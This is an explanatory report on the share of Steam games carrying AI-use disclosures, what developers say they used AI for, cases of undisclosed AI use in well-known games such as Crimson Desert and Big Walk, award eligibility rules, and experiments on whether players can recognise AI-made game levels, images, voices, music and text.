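A year's figures also keep changing after the year ends. In mid-2026 Insider Gaming quoted SteamDB's total for 2025 as 21,419 releases, about 250 more than SteamDB showed in December. Developers had probably withdrawn some games or changed their dates. They can also add labels after release. GaugeDB lists 464 labelled games released before 2024, when Steam did not yet have an AI label, including three from 2009.

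The highest figure for 2025, 24.0%, is from ploz, who counted games with the AI flag in Steam's data. Ploz's total number of games is within half a percent of SteamDB's for the same period, so the two-point gap more likely comes from which games each source records as labelled than from which games it includes.

For 2026 the cut-off date matters most, because the share rose so quickly. The developer Sulka Haro's July census found 30.8%, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*, while ploz had 40.1% by the end of October. Without November's games, SteamDB's figure would be about 39%, so these counts are closer than they look.

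### The whole catalogue and the games still to come

Trackers that divide by every game on Steam get much lower shares, since most of the catalogue is older than the rule. We Love It found labels on 18,364 of 155,371 released games, or 11.8%. GaugeDB found 18,890 among the 141,649 it had checked, or 13.3%. The two counts are 3% apart, so most of the difference in shares comes from the pages GaugeDB leaves out of its total. Both trackers have probably missed some labels, since SteamDB has 19,203 from 2024 to 2026 alone.

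Totally Human, the parent company of We Love It, produced the best-known earlier count. In July 2025 it found 7,818 labelled games, 7% of the Steam library, according to Tom's Hardware's *1 in 5 Steam games released in 2025 use generative AI*. Roughly a year earlier, the total was about 1,000. Digital Watch's *Generative AI now powers 20% of new Steam games* calls this a nearly 700% increase in AI adoption, which is misleading because Totally Human counted all labelled games to date. That total started near zero when the rule began in January 2024, so it would have multiplied even if the share of new games with a label had stayed the same. That share nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

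The 7,818 games also can't all have been on sale, because SteamDB now shows fewer labelled releases than that for the whole of 2024 and 2025, even with GaugeDB's older games added. Totally Human most likely included unreleased games that had a store page.

Unreleased games are less likely to have a label than new releases. We Love It found labels on 21.3% of unreleased games. Washenko (2026), in *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*, reported a similar share, about a fifth, for the June 2026 edition of Steam's demo event. But PC Gamer found labels on 120 of the 338 games released between 9 and 14 June, or 36%, according to The Executive Brief's *120 of 338 new Steam games (June 9-14) listed AI content*.

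One reason may be how long games take to make. A game made in a month is on the list of upcoming games only briefly, while one that takes four years can stay there for most of that time. A snapshot of the list therefore contains mostly slow projects. If AI helps people finish games quickly, labelled games will be scarcer among upcoming games than among new releases.

November's 53% is the best estimate of how likely a brand-new game is to have a label. The yearly SteamDB shares are best for following the trend, and the 12% to 13% figure covers everything on the store, including old games. None of these figures shows how common labels are among the games people play, because a game with no players counts as much as a hit.

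### What developers say they used AI for

We Love It also sorted the statements into its 18 categories by the uses they mention. The table shows the 12 most relevant ones.

| Use of AI | Released games with a label | Unreleased games with a label |
|---|---|---|
| 2D images | 65.6% | 57.7% |
| Marketing, such as store banners | 28.9% | 26.9% |
| Music | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Localization | 17.0% | 18.8% |
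| Code | 13.9% | 17.1% |
| Writing | 13.6% | 16.3% |
| Interface elements | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Voices | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Sound effects | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| No specific use named | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 3D models | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Live generation | 2.2% | 3.5% |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because one statement can mention several uses. The average labelled game falls into just over two categories. ploz sorted the statements separately, using broader groups, and got similar results: 63% for art, 30% for text and translation, 26% for the store page and marketing, 21% for music, 16% for code and 7% for voices. Random errors are unlikely to explain the similarity, but both sorters could have the same blind spots.

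Only 410 released games disclose live generation, so characters that generate speech live, like *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader, are still rare on Steam. Nearly all labels cover content the studio finished before players saw it, and images are by far the most common type.

These categories record what a developer chose to mention. Suppose the studio behind an invented card game, *Ferryman's Hand*, used AI for its card art, its translations and the ferryman's live replies. If the studio described all three, the game would count under 2D images, localization and live generation. If it wrote only "Some art and text in this game was made with AI", a reader would probably choose 2D images and writing. The statistics would then omit the translations and live replies, and the game's human-written dialogue would appear to be AI-written.

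Some categories also overlap. We Love It classes key art, a game's main promotional picture, as 2D images and store banners as marketing, but studios often make the banner from the key art. The small difference between 2D images and marketing in a single game's statement may therefore mean little.

Valve stopped requiring developers to disclose AI-written code in January 2026, yet code appears more often in the statements for unreleased games than for released ones. Many developers seem to be disclosing more than they have to, perhaps out of caution or because they don't know the rule has changed. But those who disclose only what Valve requires are missing from this row, so it doesn't measure how common AI-written code is.

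### From a vague phrase to a detailed account

Yihan Zhang's *Textual Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Usage in Modern Video Game Design* (2025) examines the wording of the statements. According to Bazzaz and Cooper's account of the study, Zhang collected 584 statements from games released in 2024, covering about a quarter of that year's labelled games by SteamDB's count. Zhang first ran them through BERTopic, a program that uses a language model to represent each text's meaning as a list of numbers. The program then groups texts with similar numbers and picks out the words that distinguish each group, which reveals common subjects without anyone choosing categories beforehand. Zhang then read selected statements closely.

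The most common areas in Zhang's sample were voice generation, visual assets, translation and localization, and support for the development workflow. Voices are more prominent there than in We Love It's table, where fewer than one in ten labelled games mention them. Zhang used BERTopic, which groups texts by similar wording, while We Love It checks each statement for each use. Zhang's sample also covers only the first year of the rule, before most of the current labels existed.

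Zhang found that developers' descriptions of their AI use vary widely, from a single vague phrase to a detailed, reflective explanation. Three statements show the range.

The AI disclosure for *My Summer Car*, a car-building simulation that has sold over 2.5 million copies, reads "some AI generated paintings found inside the main house", as quoted by Digital Watch. It tells buyers what AI made and where it appears in the game. They can avoid the game if they object to all AI art, or see that the paintings are decoration if they only mind AI in important places.

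Another developer disclosed using AI-assisted tools for "a small portion of in-game visual and audio assets". Insider Gaming calls such wording "the usual affair" for small games. This statement is longer than the *My Summer Car* one but less useful, because the assets could be the main character's face and voice or a few background textures. Nobody outside the studio can check what it considers a small portion.

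The life simulation *inZOI* has one of the fuller disclosure statements. According to JikGuard's *Nearly 8,000 games on Steam disclose GenAI use*, the statement describes how players can type a description to create textures for clothes and other items, turn pictures into 3D objects and turn videos into character movements. Buyers can tell from this that they will be using the AI themselves. The statement is less clear about the characters, whose thoughts and actions run on "sLM technology". "sLM" presumably stands for small language model, but many buyers won't know the abbreviation.

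### Small games and large ones

Games with few players are much more likely to have a label. In ploz's count of 2026 releases, 47% of games with fewer than 10 reviews had one, compared with 14% of those with 1,000 or more. Briefly's *Steam's Weird Multiplayer Games Won Out Over Generative AI Slop* reports that 17% of the demos at Steam's October 2025 demo event had a label, but only three of the top 50 did.

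Timing probably explains part of the gap in ploz's figures. Games released in October had little time to collect reviews, and they were more likely to have a label than games released earlier in the year. But timing can't explain all of the gap, since 14% is well below even the 26.4% that ploz found for October 2025.

Several other explanations are plausible, and the counts alone can't separate them. People working alone or on tiny budgets have the most to gain from an image generator. Many large games released in 2026 began development before good generators existed. Players may avoid labelled games or dislike their quality. Large studios may also be more reluctant to disclose AI use because their disclosures attract more press attention.

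Even so, some very large games have a label, including the open-world adventure *Crimson Desert*, the shooter *Arc Raiders* and the basketball game *NBA 2K27*, according to GamesRadar+. The totals count each of these as one game, the same as a puzzle game that one person generated in a weekend.

Most new releases of any kind attract almost no players. Alinea Analytics, a research firm quoted by GamesRadar+, found that 11,127 games, demos and add-ons launched on Steam in November 2026 and that only 17% ever had more than 10 people playing at once. A customer who buys mainly popular games will therefore see far fewer labels than the 53% for November suggests.

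### Why the counts are a minimum, and why they rise

The number of labelled games is a minimum for the number that use AI, because developers can leave AI out of the survey and no longer have to report AI-written code. In *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, McFerran (2026) calls the true figure "almost certainly higher" and thinks fear of a backlash is a common reason for not disclosing. A label may also cover only part of a game's AI use. One Steam reviewer in Bazzaz and Cooper's sample complained that a developer had disclosed only AI audio in a game that seemed to contain other AI content.

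However, a label doesn't always mean that the game itself contains AI content. ploz found that 8% of labelled games used AI content only on the store page. If that proportion holds for 2026, about 37% of new games, not 40%, disclosed AI content inside the game by the end of October. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) also point out in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* that a label records that a studio used AI in production, not that AI was the game's author.

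The share of labelled games could rise because more developers use AI, because more of those who use it disclose it, or because Valve's reviewers catch more omissions. Notebookcheck wrote in 2025 that AI use and disclosure had both probably increased, but that it was hard to tell which had increased more.

The yearly totals suggest that more AI use is the main cause. If developers had made the same games as before and only become more honest, the number of unlabelled games would have fallen. Instead, it rose slightly while the number of labelled games more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. Greater honesty may still have contributed, because new unlabelled games could have replaced those whose developers began to disclose AI use.

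The rise is all the more striking because Valve's narrower rule of January 2026 should have reduced the share of games with a label.

itch.io had a similar surge in new games. 松本 reports that the number of game pages created there each day rose from about 3,000 in early August 2026 to about 6,000 at the end of October, while downloads and purchases did not double. When someone asked why, itch.io's official account told them to guess. This is further evidence that people are making more games, and not merely disclosing more, though it doesn't prove that AI is the reason. By early November, according to McFerran, itch.io had introduced the AI filter that its administrator had promised two years earlier.

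Stricter review is the hardest cause to assess because only Valve knows how often reviewers send games back over missing statements. If the AI checks that Valve mentioned on 3 November have made this more common, the share would rise without any change in how developers work. But the share was 49.9% in October, so stricter review can't explain much of the growth before November unless the checks had already become stricter.

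The number of games without a label also rose that autumn. Applying ploz's October share to SteamDB's total gives about 1,900 unlabelled releases for October, compared with 2,463 in November. Some of the increase may be games with AI-written code and purchased art, which need no label.

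## Undisclosed AI use in well-known games

Counts of labelled games leave out every game whose developer used AI and didn't report it. Pabisz (2026), in *Wysyp gier wykorzystujących AI na Steamie to już smutny fakt*, writes that on average 10 of the 16 games on the front page of a recent Steam Next Fest had an AI notice, and considers it worse that other developers conceal their use. Nobody can count the concealed cases directly. The known cases emerged because a player noticed something odd, a former employee complained or the studio admitted it, so they mostly involve games with large audiences.

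In seven cases from 2024 to 2026, studios forgot to replace a placeholder asset, added a notice only after complaints, or disagreed with players about what counts as AI use. Outsourcing is another plausible cause of undisclosed AI use, but it was not clearly the cause in any of these cases. Valve did not announce action against any of the seven games.

### Placeholders that stayed in the game

*Crimson Desert*, an open-world adventure by the Korean studio Pearl Abyss, came out in March 2026. Within days, players posted screenshots of in-game paintings with warped shapes and other errors typical of image generators. The Steam page had no AI notice, although customers had been able to pre-order the game for months, as GameGrin's *Crimson Desert's Pearl Abyss Admits to Undisclosed AI Use in Steam* points out.

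Pearl Abyss quickly confirmed the players' suspicions. In a statement quoted in VGC's *Crimson Desert developer apologizes for ‘accidental’ inclusion of AI art* (2026), it said it had made some 2D props with experimental AI tools to explore tone and atmosphere early in production, and had always intended to replace them. It apologised for leaving them in and for not disclosing its use of AI, and promised to audit every asset in the game. Mike Ybarra, a former head of the game company Blizzard, asked why the studio should apologise when AI will be in every game.

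The studio then added a notice to the Steam page. According to GosuGamers, the notice said that AI was "used in a supplementary capacity during the creation of some 2D prop assets". A patch replaced the paintings just over a week after launch, and Push Square (2026) published some of the old paintings beside the new ones.

The explanation is believable, but "early production" has to be read loosely, since Pearl Abyss announced the game in 2019, about three years before image generators came into wide use. If the studio had kept a list of AI placeholders as artists made them, it could have found the paintings before launch. Push Square expects tight deadlines to cause more such oversights.

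The new notice mentioned only 2D props, which may have been too narrow. MobileSyrup reported that players were still accusing Pearl Abyss of using AI for the German and Spanish translations. Nobody seems to have proved the accusation, but if it was right, the notice left out localization, which Valve lists on its form. The game still had an AI notice in December 2026, long after the patch, but buyers can't tell from the notice whether any AI content remains.

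*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, a role-playing game by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, had a similar problem a year earlier but attracted much less attention at the time. The A.V. Club describes screenshots from around its launch in April 2025 that show a pillar covered in posters with AI-generated text and images. The Steam page apparently had no AI notice. Sandfall removed the posters in a patch soon after release without publicising the change, and later said they were placeholder textures its testers had missed. In July it told the Spanish newspaper El País that it had used "some, not much" generative AI. The matter became a major controversy only in December, when the studio lost two awards over it.

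*The Alters*, a survival game by the Polish company 11 bit studios, came out in June 2025, also without an AI notice. Players found that the text on a background screen in one scene began with a chatbot's offer of a revised version. Some Brazilian Portuguese subtitles opened with a similar line introducing a translation. 11 bit studios said the screen text was a placeholder it had overlooked. The subtitles were for some videos added late in development. The studio had knowingly used AI to translate them in time for launch and planned to have its usual translators correct them afterwards.

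*The Alters* involved two different kinds of undisclosed AI use. A studio that mistakenly believes it has replaced all its AI placeholders can honestly tell Valve that its game contains no AI content, but it can't honestly say so if it has chosen to release AI-translated subtitles.

### Notices that came late

In December 2024, players of Activision's shooter *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* noticed a loading screen with a zombie Santa Claus who seemed to have six fingers on one hand. The game had been on sale since October, and its Steam page had no AI notice. One appeared in February 2025, stating only that the team used generative AI tools to help develop some in-game assets. The notice confirmed players' broader suspicion that the game used AI, but it did not establish whether AI drew the Santa, because Activision did not identify the assets.

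In August 2026, a former lead writer alleged that Saber Interactive had replaced them with ChatGPT midway through development of *Rideshare Stimulator* and that the game's Steam page did not disclose any AI use, according to GamesRadar+'s *Saber Interactive "replaced me with ChatGPT midway through development"*. Saber's chief executive argued with the writer in public. During the dispute, the company added an AI disclosure, according to GamesRadar+'s *Saber finally adds AI disclosure to Rideshare Stimulator*.

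The late notice supports the writer's complaint about disclosure. It is weaker evidence for the claim about the job, because a company can use AI in a game without replacing a particular person with it. Valve's form also covers content, not staffing. Saber would not have needed a notice if it had used ChatGPT for early drafts and then had people write every line that players read.

### Disagreements about what counts

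After players complained about the AI disclosure on the Steam page for the remake of *Tomb Raider*, the developer Crystal Dynamics described the finished content as "human-crafted". The Techdirt article *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds* calls this confusing. Since January 2026, Valve has asked studios only about AI content in the game itself or its marketing, so a studio whose finished content was all made by people would have nothing to disclose.

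Several explanations could reconcile the two statements. Crystal Dynamics may have filled in the form cautiously, or it may have used AI content only in its marketing. It may also regard a generated picture as human-crafted once an artist has reworked it. Valve doesn't specify how much reworking that would take, so a buyer can't tell from the notice which explanation is right.

The dispute over *Big Walk*, a co-op game by the Australian studio House House, was about code. The game came out in August 2026 without an AI notice. On 10 November the studio described its use of chatbots in a statement, which Demonxz95 reproduces in *House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk*. Near the end of development, House House had consulted chatbots, mainly to research problems in other companies' code. Its programmers sometimes copied snippets from the replies and modified them. The studio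 estimated that "well under 0.1%" of the game's code had any connection with this, and said that it had not used generative AI for anything else.

House House described one example in which the game ran 50% slower for about 20 seconds around sunrise and sunset because the Unity engine was drawing shadows cast by objects far behind the player. The developers searched Unity's code, then spoke to an engineer at Unity, who concluded that what they wanted wasn't possible. After a few dead ends, a chatbot suggested a fix of about ten lines, which worked once the developers had changed it extensively.

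The studio said it had not added a notice because Steam "does not request disclosure of code or chatbot usage". This is a reasonable reading of the current form. *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game* (Popular AI, 2026) agrees that this case falls outside what Valve asks developers to disclose, but adds that Valve has not exempted all generated code. The only effect of the ten lines that players could notice was a smoother sunset.

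Some players were angry anyway, and GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use* reported refunds and negative Steam reviews. Demonxz95 notes, however, that more than half of the reviews posted on the day of the discovery were positive. House House apologised to people whose standards it had not met and called its lack of an internal AI policy a failure. It also worried that voluntary disclosures like its own might help make AI seem normal or inevitable. This is an unusual argument against voluntary disclosure because it comes from a studio that sympathises with AI's opponents.

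### When an award has its own rule

Awards can set stricter conditions than stores. The Indie Game Awards, organised by Six One Indie, exclude all "games developed using generative AI". This covers the whole of development, so a game is excluded even if no AI material remains in the finished product. A game made with AI only for its placeholder backgrounds would not need a notice on Steam if those were replaced before launch, but it could not enter these awards.

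In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards named *Clair Obscur* Game of the Year and Debut Game, but withdrew both prizes within days. The organisers said in a statement quoted by GamesRadar+ that a Sandfall representative had agreed when entering the game that its development involved no generative AI, but that the studio confirmed on the day of the ceremony that it had used AI art. Kotaku reports that Mike Towndrow of Six One Indie gave the same account in a video. The prizes went to the runners-up, *Blue Prince* and *Sorry We're Closed*, according to VGC's *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33 Game of the Year award pulled*.

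Sandfall therefore had two problems, the AI use itself and the inaccurate answer on its entry, and removing the posters from the game solved neither. The Game Awards, a separate and much larger event, had also chosen *Clair Obscur* as its game of the year. It did not revoke the award, although Demonxz95 mistakenly writes that it did.

The Independent Games Festival (IGF) suggests that entrants describe their AI use, and House House did so when it entered *Big Walk*. On 9 November 2026, the day before the studio's public statement, 19 of the festival's jurors announced that they would not vote for any game that used generative AI "in any capacity". They cited harm to jobs, the environment and AI's users, and the training of models on people's work without consent. They saw no reason to treat programming differently from other creative work, and they asked the festival to exclude games with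 AI-generated work in future years.

The jurors spoke only for themselves, and their letter did not name *Big Walk*, but LeBlanc (2026) reports in *House House Discloses AI Use For 'Under 0.1%' Of Big Walk's Code* that the game was one reason for the letter. Demonxz95 writes that the festival disqualified *Big Walk*, but Popular AI looked for such a ruling and had found none by 28 November. The pledge could still hurt the game's chances, because a panel of only about seven to ten jurors chooses the finalists in each category, and a few withheld votes could decide the outcome.

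Showing that AI wrote only a small percentage of a game's code doesn't address objections to how companies trained the model. But a ban on any AI use is hard to apply. Popular AI asks whether a game should lose a vote if a programmer asked a chatbot to explain an error message and then wrote the fix alone, or read an AI-assisted answer on a forum. The programmer might not know that AI was involved in the forum answer. Jurors would depend on entrants' honesty, and the strictest jurors would penalise the entrants who kept the most careful records.

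### How people find out, and what each kind of evidence proves

Most of these disputes start with visible errors, because anyone with a copy of the game can look for them. A six-fingered hand or a painting full of warped objects is a good reason to ask the studio whether it used AI. It isn't proof, because an artist combining parts of several photographs can produce equally strange results. The paintings in *Crimson Desert* raised suspicions of AI use, which Pearl Abyss then confirmed.

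A chatbot reply, or less often a prompt, left in a game's text is much stronger evidence of AI use. Chatbots often begin their answers with a line describing what they have done, which no translator would add to a subtitle, except perhaps as a joke. Other players can rule out a doctored screenshot by finding the same line in their own copies. The line shows only that someone used a chatbot for that passage. The rest of the script may be entirely human work, and either an employee or a contractor could have left the line there.

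Some players search a game's files for metadata or watermarks left by an AI generator. A valid signed record can show which tool produced or edited a picture, but it may not show how much the tool contributed. An artist might have painted the scene and used a generative feature only to extend one corner. A missing record doesn't prove that a picture was made without AI, because many AI-generated files lose their records or never had one. None of the seven cases depended on this method.

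Archived copies of a store page can show what a studio told buyers and when. If a copy of a Steam page from January has no AI notice and one from March does, the developer cannot plausibly claim that the notice was always there. The exact date it was added remains uncertain, and a missing notice doesn't prove that the game contained AI content at the time. Archives are most useful when the studio has already admitted using AI and the remaining question is whether it disclosed this before or after people complained.

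Staff can reveal AI use that leaves no trace in the finished game, such as AI-assisted code and discarded drafts. But a former employee may have a grievance, know only part of the project or have left before the studio replaced the material. A studio's own admission is more convincing because it usually damages the studio, but it can still understate how much AI the studio used. Popular AI points out that House House did not publish its ten-line fix, so outsiders can't check how much of the chatbot's suggestion remained.

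All five methods work better for proving AI use than for ruling it out. Players who find no errors, text or metadata learn very little about how a studio made its game.

### A studio that had to show its work

This also makes false accusations difficult to answer. *Catly*, a game about cats by the studio SuperAuthenti, appeared in a trailer at The Game Awards in December 2024. Viewers suspected that AI had generated the trailer, the game or both. They pointed to the hyperrealistic style, apparent AI errors in the promotional pictures and a vague description on Steam. Suspicion grew when images disappeared from the game's website.

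SuperAuthenti denied using generative AI for either the trailer or the game, and said it did not believe AI tools at the time could produce such a trailer. It also showed journalists from IGN and Game Developer work in progress that appeared to confirm the studio had made the trailer without generative AI. A week after the announcement, it released a second trailer with footage of people playing the game.

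The unfinished material was far better evidence than the denial because it showed intermediate stages that an AI video generator would not normally produce. However, it could clear the studio only for the work it covered, which was mainly the trailer. The case also shows that style can mislead viewers, who took the smooth, hyperrealistic cats as a sign of AI even though artists can make such images with ordinary 3D software.

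Artists who keep their sketches, layered files and early versions can answer this kind of accusation fairly easily, but those who delete them after delivering the final picture may only be able to deny it. A small studio that has its working files may still not be able to get two major publications to examine them.

### Which rules the studios broke

The studios in these cases did not all have the same disclosure obligations, though players often describe every case as a failure to disclose. The table gives the most likely reading of each case under the rule in force at the time. Valve has not published a ruling on any of them.

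| Game | Did the studio break Steam's rule? | Did it break an award's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| *Crimson Desert* | Yes, by releasing AI paintings without a notice | No known case |
| *Clair Obscur* | Probably, until it removed the posters | Yes, at the Indie Game Awards |
| *The Alters* | Yes, because of the subtitles and the screen text | No known case |
| *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6* | Probably, until it added the notice | No known case |
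| *Rideshare Stimulator* | Possibly, if AI content was in the game or its marketing | No known case |
| *Tomb Raider* remake | No, since it had a notice | No known case |
| *Big Walk* | Probably not, since it reports using AI only for code | No known breach; 19 IGF jurors apply a stricter standard of their own |

*Big Walk* is the clearest example of players feeling let down where no store rule seems to have applied. Players can also be left without a rule to protect them when a studio breaks one store's rule but not another's. People who bought *Crimson Desert* on PlayStation saw the same paintings as Steam customers, but Valve's rule covered only Steam, and Sony has no public rule that would have required a notice. Pearl Abyss's apology covered both groups.

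### No public penalty from a store

As of early December 2026, no report has surfaced of Steam or any other store removing or penalising a mainstream game for a missing AI disclosure. The games in the table that lacked a required notice stayed on sale while their studios fixed the problem. According to 80 Level's *Steam Has Clarified Its Rules on the Use of AI in* (2026), Steam's requirement is mandatory but poorly enforced, and Valve probably never policed AI use that stayed inside the studio.

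Valve may enforce the rule in private. It could have asked Activision or Pearl Abyss to add a notice, and neither company would have had to tell the public. Its reviewers can also hold back an unreleased game until the developer corrects the survey. But without public cases, other developers have no example to deter them.

A few games were removed for reasons related to AI other than a failure to disclose it. Niche Gamer reported that Valve had retired a small game from Steam because of an AI feature. The game's developer said that players had to supply their own API key to switch the feature on, and that the studio had taken the feature out after Valve raised concerns. Valve was then still refusing games because the ownership of AI content was unclear, and it removed this one because of what the feature could produce.

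Eero Laine, the developer of the free card game *Hardest*, had it removed from Steam. Laine had released the game in July 2025 with AI-generated card illustrations, which saved money on a solo student project. According to tbreak, Laine decided to withdraw it permanently on 30 January after conversations with a new partner, having come to see the game's existence as harmful to the industry.

Epic removed a seller from Fab, its marketplace for game assets, after the complaints about untagged AI products. This is the closest thing to a public penalty, though the seller's customers were developers rather than players.

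## Whether players can recognise AI-made content

When a studio leaves AI use out of its disclosure, the store mostly relies on players to notice it. Experiments suggest that most people are poor at this, and that their guesses, right or wrong, are closely related to how much they enjoy what they are playing.

### An experiment with Mario and Sokoban levels

*Playing the Imitation Game* (Bazzaz and Cooper, 2026) is the most direct test with playable content. People played short levels without being told who or what had made them. The levels were for *Super Mario Bros.*, in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, and *Sokoban*, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Each game had 15 levels designed by people and 15 generated ones. The human-made Mario levels were from the original game.

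The generated levels came from six research systems published between 2017 and 2023. The researchers picked levels at random from those that players could finish and had no obvious flaws, such as incomplete pipes. They called all the levels AI-generated, but only a third came from language models. Some of the others came from programs that place tiles under constraints, which is closer to procedural generation.

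The researchers recruited 154 adults in the United States through an online research platform, and 142 gave valid responses. Each person played six levels, for a median of 42 seconds per level. After each level, players guessed whether a human or an AI had made it, said how confident they were, and rated the level on five scales. They received no training and never learned the right answers.

Players guessed correctly in 430 of the 812 trials analysed (53%). Random guessing would give 50%, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.099). The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.5% to 56.4%, so players may have had a slight ability to tell the levels apart, but probably not much more.

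People who played games often were more confident than others but no more accurate, and those who rarely played did better than those who played weekly or daily. Nearly everyone had played *Super Mario Bros.* before, but this did not improve their accuracy. The sample had too few experienced level designers to show whether they are more accurate.

Players also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One level began with an enemy right beside the player's character. One player thought no human would design a game that way, while another thought it was a prank and so must have been designed by a human.

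Players could barely tell the levels apart, but they gave clearly worse ratings to those they believed an AI had made. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Scale | Player believed an AI made the level | Player believed a human made it |
|---|---|---|
| Fun | 2.92 | 3.72 |
| Frustration | 3.60 | 2.84 |
| Design quality | 2.70 | 3.57 |
| Challenge | 3.88 | 3.65 |
| Surprise | 2.65 | 2.62 |

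Whether players believed AI had made a level was significantly related to every rating except surprise, but whether AI had actually made it was not significantly related to any rating. People had made nearly half of the levels that players took for AI work, so human designers often got the lower ratings that went with that belief.

### How belief could lower a rating

Players' beliefs about whether AI made a level can affect their ratings even when its actual source does not. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people play a human-made level and another 100 play an equally good AI-made one. Half of each group guesses that an AI made the level. Every player would otherwise rate the level 3.7 for fun, but those who suspect AI deduct 0.8.

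| True source | Rating from the 50 who guess "human" | Rating from the 50 who guess "AI" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| AI | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |

The two levels have the same average, so comparing them by true source shows no difference. Grouping the scores by who players believed made the level shows a gap of 0.8, the same as in the experiment. Players' suspicion of AI use lowered the human designer's score by 0.4 points on average, although no AI was involved.

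However, the same table could arise without belief lowering any rating. Half the players of each level might get stuck, have less fun, and conclude from their frustration that an AI designed it. Players in the experiment stated their guess before they rated the level but after they had played it, so the order of the questions doesn't rule this out. Bazzaz and Cooper acknowledge that the cause could run either way.

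What readers believe about who wrote a poem can change how they rate it. In one experiment, researchers told some readers that named poets had written the poems and told others that an AI program had. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the first group rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale.

Other readers were not told who wrote the poems. They rated each poem and then guessed whether a human or an AI had written it, and they rated poems they took for human work 0.89 points higher than those they took for AI work. Because they rated first, these readers may have treated their enjoyment as evidence of a human author. If so, it misled them, because on average they rated the AI poems higher (5.30 against 4.18). Both processes probably occur in games too.

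### Pictures, voices, music and text

Games also contain art, speech, songs and writing, and researchers have tested how well people recognise AI in each. Chen and colleagues also analysed a public test from late 2024 that is the closest to game art because it used paintings and illustrations. Two other image tests used photographs. Kim and Kim (2026) tested portraits in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, and Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult cases for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*.

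*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online listening game with clips from 138 speech systems. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of songs and had people say which ones were AI-generated. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026, most of them about text. The table includes three of those text studies.

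| Source | Material | Participants | Correct answers | Date of the AI material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Paintings and illustrations | 11,123 | 60% (median) | 2024 or earlier |
| Kim and Kim | Photographic portraits | 1,664 | 85% | July 2025 |
| Pavão | Difficult photographs | 165 | 54% | 2025 or earlier |
| Müller and Choong | English speech | 1,768 | 69% | Old and new systems, 2026 or earlier |
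| Figueiredo and colleagues | Songs | 308 | 60%, when listeners picked one song of a pair | July 2023 to February 2025 |
| Ramos | Stories in Hungarian | 576 | 66% | 2026 or earlier |
| Ramos | Restaurant reviews | 151 | 53% | 2025 or earlier |
| Ramos | English-to-Arabic translations | 20 | 28% | 2025 or earlier |

The image results range from near chance to 85%, largely because the tests used different pictures. In the portrait test, people recognised 88.9% of images from Google's Imagen 3 but 80.4% of those from ChatGPT-4o, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). In a study of landscapes and buildings that Ramos includes, people spotted 64% of AI images overall but only 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev. Accuracy varies even more between individual pictures. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts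 in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that it ranged from 32% to 99% across AI images.

Ramos found that people recognise AI voices more reliably than AI images, and images more reliably than text. But the 69% figure for speech is probably too high for the voices in current games, because the test included many older systems. When Müller and Choong looked only at fake clips from commercial services, such as ElevenLabs, listeners correctly identified 61.3% of them.

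Listeners have also become more suspicious of real voices. In a similar test in 2021, they correctly accepted 72.7% of genuine recordings. In the new test they accepted 64.1% and judged the rest fake. Players could easily mistake a voice actor with an unusual delivery for AI.

In the music test, listeners did no better than chance (53%) when the two songs were paired at random. They reached 66% when the songs were very similar, which presumably made differences in the vocals or production easier to hear. The lower figure is more relevant to games, where players rarely hear a song next to a human-made counterpart. Both figures exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners chose both songs, neither song or "cannot tell".

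In a much larger survey of 9,000 people, which produced the best-known figure on AI music, the streaming service Deezer (2025) found that 97% couldn't tell AI songs from human ones. TRT World's *Humans no longer able to distinguish AI-generated music from human-made tracks* (2025) explains that each person heard two AI clips and one human one, and 97% is the share of people who didn't identify all three correctly, not the share of wrong answers. Someone who flipped a coin for each clip would get all three right one time in eight, so participants, at 3%, did worse than guessing. The choice of clips may have misled them. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock music, and the human one came from a 1970 album.

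For text, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six earlier experiments in which 4,600 people were 50% to 52% accurate. It also cites a study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In the translation study in the table, the 20 participants usually took machine translations for human ones, even though they were university language instructors. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but the result suggests that even a careful reader may not recognise a competent AI translation of a game.

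Some kinds of expertise do help:

- In the art test, self-described experts got 66.9% right, against 59.0% for people with no knowledge of art. Bazzaz and Cooper cite a 2024 study in which artists reached 87% within their own specialities while the general public stayed close to chance.
- People who rated their computer skills at the top of the scale did about four points better than others at recognising voices.
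- Listeners who had played an instrument for more than ten years, or who already knew about AI music, did better at recognising songs.
- People who use language models daily for writing can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*.

These groups know either the craft or the AI tools well. Playing many games apparently doesn't provide the same knowledge.

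Content from newer models may be harder to recognise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that AI content had become harder to distinguish from real content since January 2025. Studios now have newer image and music generators than the ones in these tests, and even the 85% for portraits is for generators from mid-2025. Recognition may not decline steadily, though, because people may also learn to spot new flaws.

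### How a commercial game differs from a test

A player may spend 40 hours with a game and see hundreds of pictures. This should make AI use easier to discover than in a 42-second viewing, because a single obvious mistake can reveal it. If a studio generates 200 card illustrations, a suspicious player needs to find only one malformed hand that the studio missed.

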